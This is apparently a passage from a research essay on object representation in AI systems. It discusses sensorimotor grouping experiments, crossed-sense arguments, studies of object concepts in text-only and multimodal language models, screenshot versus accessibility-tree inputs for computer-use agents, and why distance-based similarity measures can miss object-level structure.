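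The agent recorded how often a given movement led from one reading to another. Within an object, these links held from scene to scene because the object's pattern moved as a whole, but links between an object and its surroundings broke when the object moved. Clustering the readings by how reliably they led to each other produced three strong groups, one for each object, and a weak group for the original background. The borders lay where predictability dropped, as Greff and colleagues suggested they should.

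The environment was easy, though. The random patterns made most readings distinctive, and the agent stored only the roughly 10% with the highest contrast. Two objects with the same pattern would have given the same readings, so the method would have merged them. The agent could move only its sensor, so the researchers moved the objects. Laflaquière and colleagues add that an agent has no way, and no reason, to divide an environment whose parts always move together. This applies to the glued blocks as long as they stay glued.

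In another of their simulations, the agent learned how the image on a simple retina shifts when the eye moves. In scenes made of white squares, it found regularities caused by the shifting image and others caused by straight edges in the scene. In scenes of pure noise, it found only those caused by the shifting image. So some of the structure a model learns comes from its sensor, whatever the world contains. Anyone who changes a system's sensors and then finds different units inside it has to rule out that the difference comes only from the sensors.

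Formal research on symmetry also suggests that still observations aren't enough. A symmetry here is a transformation that changes some properties of the world and leaves the rest alone, such as moving one block sideways. Dean, Alonso and Mondragón (2023), in *Algebras of actions in an agent's representations of the world*, cite a proof that a system can't learn a representation based on such symmetries from observations of separate states. Its training must include transitions between states. They conclude that the agent has to interact with the world, but a recording of another robot's actions and their results would also contain transitions, so the proof may not require the system to act for itself. They also extend the earlier theory to actions it left out, such as irreversible ones. Breaking the glue is one such action, and it turns one movable body into two.

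### The claim that objects need crossed senses

In *The Sensation Modulating Network* (May 2026), Nagarjuna and Karnam argue that a system needs at least two senses to identify objects. They reason that each sense detects only one property, such as hardness or warmth, while an object has several. The system must therefore have senses whose readings change together when it probes one place. If a robot presses harder on a cushion, for example, the pressure on its finger, the visible dent and the warmth all change at once, which marks the cushion as an object. With M senses that each give a yes-or-no reading, the system could distinguish up to 2^M combinations of properties, though the actual number would be lower because properties such as size and weight tend to go together.

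The first premise is doubtful. A single camera records colour, shape and motion at the same place. DINOv2, which learned from images alone, distinguished two pixel-identical zebras in one picture, though perhaps only by their locations. Nagarjuna and Karnam could reply that colour and shape count as separate senses, but then one camera would be enough. They also claim that more sensors of the same kind add no new objects. Brette's robot is a counterexample to the general idea behind this claim, because its second microphone makes it possible to measure the delay between the two, which neither microphone could provide alone.

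They also claim only that crossed senses give a system kinds, such as something warm, hard and dark, which is less than the word "object" suggests. To recognise an individual, they say, a system would also have to keep track of places and assume that no two things occupy the same place at once. Their simulated body has not yet passed a test of crossed senses. An early version used features the researchers had defined by hand, and they have postponed a proper test.

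It is easier to defend the weaker claim that a second sense helps a system distinguish a solid body from paint or shadow. A fair test would train two copies of the same network on scenes like the two blocks, giving one the matching heat images and the other heat images from unrelated scenes. Both networks would then have the same number of inputs and differ only in whether the extra input is informative. Researchers could measure grouping, identity and permanence separately, since the three are unlikely to improve together. Heat images show the border between the blocks, but they contain no direct information about the glue and can't be used to identify a block after it has cooled.

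Some of the experiments on binding and planning changed a system's input. Buzeta and colleagues trained their small transformer further on pictures, and their results are fairly direct evidence that a new kind of input can change how a network binds properties. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider replaced images with true state variables, but they measured prediction and reward, which don't show how a model divides up its world.

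### Object concepts with and without pictures

Language models allow comparisons on a much larger scale, because some learned from text alone and others from text and images. Many of these comparisons use the odd-one-out task. In an example from *VICE* (2022), a participant decides which two of a suit, a flamingo and a car are most alike, leaving the third as the odd one out. Researchers then look for a list of numbers for each object that would explain the choices, so objects that people often pair get similar lists.

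Du, Fu and colleagues collected 4.7 million such judgements on 1,854 objects from text-only and multimodal models for *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (2024), published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. The judgements cover less than half a percent of the roughly 1.06 billion possible sets of three objects, so the fitted lists, each with 66 numbers, have to predict the rest. The researchers could interpret the dimensions, and objects clustered by meaning much as they do for people. The lists also matched patterns of activity in brain regions that respond to particular categories.

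*Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025) describes a database with a similar number of human judgements on the same objects: 4.7 million choices among photographs by 12,340 participants. According to Xinhua (2025), multimodal models agreed with the human choices more consistently than text-only models did. This fits the idea that pictures help, but multimodal and text-only models usually also differ in size and training text. Training on text alone can also produce substantial agreement with people. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) used concepts derived from language models to predict people's choices among photographs, and presents the results as evidence that human-like concepts can emerge from predicting text.

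In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) examined which parts of a concept can be learned from text. (Qihui Xu, the lead author, is not the Xu who studied infants.) Models and people rated about 4,442 words on 18 scales. Seven scales covered properties not tied to particular senses or movements, such as how exciting a thing is. Six asked about the senses, such as how much one experiences a flower by smelling it, and five asked about actions with parts of the body, such as the torso. The table counts the scales on which a model's agreement with individual people was not significantly lower than people's agreement with each other.

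| Model | Training input | General scales (of 7) | Sensory scales (of 6) | Action scales (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | Text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| PaLM | Text | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | Text and images | 3 | 0 | 0 |

All four models did worst on the sensory and action scales, as one would expect if text leaves out much of what people learn through their bodies. In other analyses, Xu and colleagues found that models with visual training matched people better on scales related to vision. But the table doesn't isolate the effect of images. GPT-4 also improved on the general scales and on action, where pictures should help less, so some of its lead over GPT-3.5 probably comes from being a more capable model. Gemini was also trained on images, yet it didn't reach the human level on any sensory scale. The models are also old by the standards of late 2026.

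In *Multimodal Human Perception of Object Dimensions*, Burger, Varlet and colleagues (2025) controlled one of these differences, the amount of information given to the predictor. They tried to predict 49 dimensions, such as "made of metal", "red" and "tool-related", that explain people's odd-one-out choices. Each predictor used 200 features, taken from a vision network, from a language model that received only the object's name, or half from each. Adding language features helped when the visual features came from the network's early layers, but helped little with the late layers, which were already the best visual predictors.

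One explanation is that vision alone can lead to much the same concepts as language. But the vision network, CORnet-S, had learned to sort photographs into categories that people had named, so human labels had helped shape its late layers. The combined set also had half as many visual features as the vision-only set, which may have hidden some of the benefit of language.

All of these studies concern categories. A model that puts "mug" near "cup" and far from "flamingo" has a useful concept of mugs, but the odd-one-out task never requires it to tell which of two mugs it saw before, so the task doesn't test individuation in a scene. The probes of DINOv2-Large's later layers suggest that a network could become more human-like in its concepts while losing track of individual objects.

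### Screenshots, accessibility trees and page code

Software agents that operate a computer also have an interface, which developers can change without changing the model. An agent may receive a screenshot, the page's code, or the accessibility tree, which browsers produce for screen readers and which lists the items on a page with their roles and names. An agent with a screenshot usually acts by giving the coordinates of a click, while an agent with the tree or the code can refer to an item directly.

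Suppose an online shop sells a blue mug and a white bowl, each with its own "Add to basket" button. The table shows what the three kinds of input typically contain.

| Item on the page | Screenshot | Accessibility tree | Page code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical buttons | Two similar regions in different places | Two entries, often with the same name | Two elements in different parts of the code |
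| Icon with no label | A visible shape | A button without a useful name | An element, sometimes with a telling attribute |
| Mug inside a photograph | Visible, but not marked out | At most a description of the photograph | At most a description and a file address |
| Button behind a pop-up | Partly or wholly out of view | Often still in the list | Still in the code |
| Twenty chairs drawn by a program on one canvas | Twenty visible shapes | Often a single entry | One element and the program that draws it |

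Each of the three inputs misses some distinctions that another captures. If the shop replaces the photograph of a blue mug with one of a red mug, the screenshot changes, but the tree may stay the same. The code may contain a button that the pop-up hides in the screenshot. Actions reduce some of these differences, since an agent with screenshots can close the pop-up and look again. As with the push on the blocks, the action makes a hidden difference visible.

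With the tree or the code, the agent starts from items that a web developer has already separated, much like the tracker that McMillen and Yilmaz supplied with the outline of every block. If an agent completes more tasks with the tree than with screenshots, this may show that a ready-made division of the page helps it plan, but it does not show that the model is good at finding objects. If the agent does better with screenshots, that may be because the tree left out the photograph or the chairs.

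Task success is an indirect measure of which entities an agent recognises, because an agent can also fail by misreading the instructions, planning badly or clicking a few pixels off target. A more direct comparison would keep the model and tasks the same and ask each version of the agent to list the separate items on the page, say which of the two identical buttons belongs to the mug, and find that button again after the layout changes. The last request tests whether the agent can track the same button over time, and an agent that remembered only the button's coordinates would get it wrong.

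Researchers also have to decide what counts as part of the agent. Brette gives the example of a reflex that keeps the eye on a moving object. If the reflex counts as part of the world, the object's motion reaches the system as a change in eye position instead of a shift in the image. A tool that turns "click the mug's button" into a mouse movement can also be counted as part of the agent or part of its surroundings. If it is part of the surroundings, the agent's interface already includes buttons.

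### Whether different systems converge

Some researchers argue that models trained on different data come to represent the world in the same way, an idea known as the platonic representation hypothesis. They reason that the same world produces both photographs and text, so a model that predicts either well enough should end up with similar internal structure. The results on object concepts give this some support, since text-only models group objects much as people do. The blocks example also gives it some support, since a force sensor and a camera can both be used to distinguish glued blocks from loose ones.

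Others hold that what a system can represent depends on how it is coupled to the world. Ring (2021), in *Representing Knowledge as Predictions (and State as Knowledge)*, goes furthest, hypothesizing that all knowledge is private and consists of predictions about one's own senses and actions. On this view, knowing that my keys are in my pocket means predicting what I would feel if I put my hand there. Ring supports this with a detailed thought experiment in which an agent builds twelve layers of predictions, from pixels, touch and force up to walls, rooms and floor plans. The thought experiment shows how such knowledge could be built, but not that all knowledge has this form. Dean and colleagues make the more modest claim that an agent's internal state can reflect only what its sensors deliver.

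Text is an awkward case for both sides. A language model has never pushed a block, but the people who wrote its training text have, and they wrote down some of what they learned through their senses. This indirect connection to the world explains how the model can learn that hot things burn. It also fits the finding by Xu and colleagues that its concepts are least human-like for bodily movement, which people may rarely describe in detail.

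The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Ay and Löhr note that two agents can share some distinctions about their common world while each makes others that the other can't. They add that two different distinctions can count as the same if they coincide with probability one. Suppose one system has only a heat camera that takes single images, and another has an ordinary camera and can push. Strictly speaking, they share only trivial distinctions. But if the hot block is on the left in every glued pair in the training scenes and on the right in every loose pair, the two systems will always sort those scenes the same way. A researcher comparing them would find perfect agreement on similar scenes, but agreement only half the time on scenes where heat and glue vary independently.

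The strength of evidence for convergence depends on the scenes used to test it. In ordinary photographs and text, many properties go together, as roundness, colour and juiciness do in an orange, so two models could agree on nearly all of these cases while using different criteria for what counts as one thing. Painted stripes, glued handles and hot blocks in cold piles would be better tests because they separate properties that usually go together.

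The usual way of measuring agreement raises a further problem. Researchers often compare how far apart two models place the same pairs of items, as Xu and colleagues did in one of their analyses. Consider again two blocks on a line at positions p₁ and p₂. One model stores the positions, and another stores u = (p₁ + p₂)/√2 and v = (p₁ − p₂)/√2, which are a rescaled mean and difference. If two scenes differ by Δp₁ and Δp₂, the squared distance between them in the second model is

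(Δp₁ + Δp₂)²/2 + (Δp₁ − Δp₂)²/2 = Δp₁² + Δp₂²,

exactly as in the first. The comparison would score the two models as identical, although one keeps a separate number for each block and the other mixes the blocks together. Even perfect agreement on distances is therefore compatible with complete disagreement about object-level structure, and researchers would need to move one block and see which numbers change.
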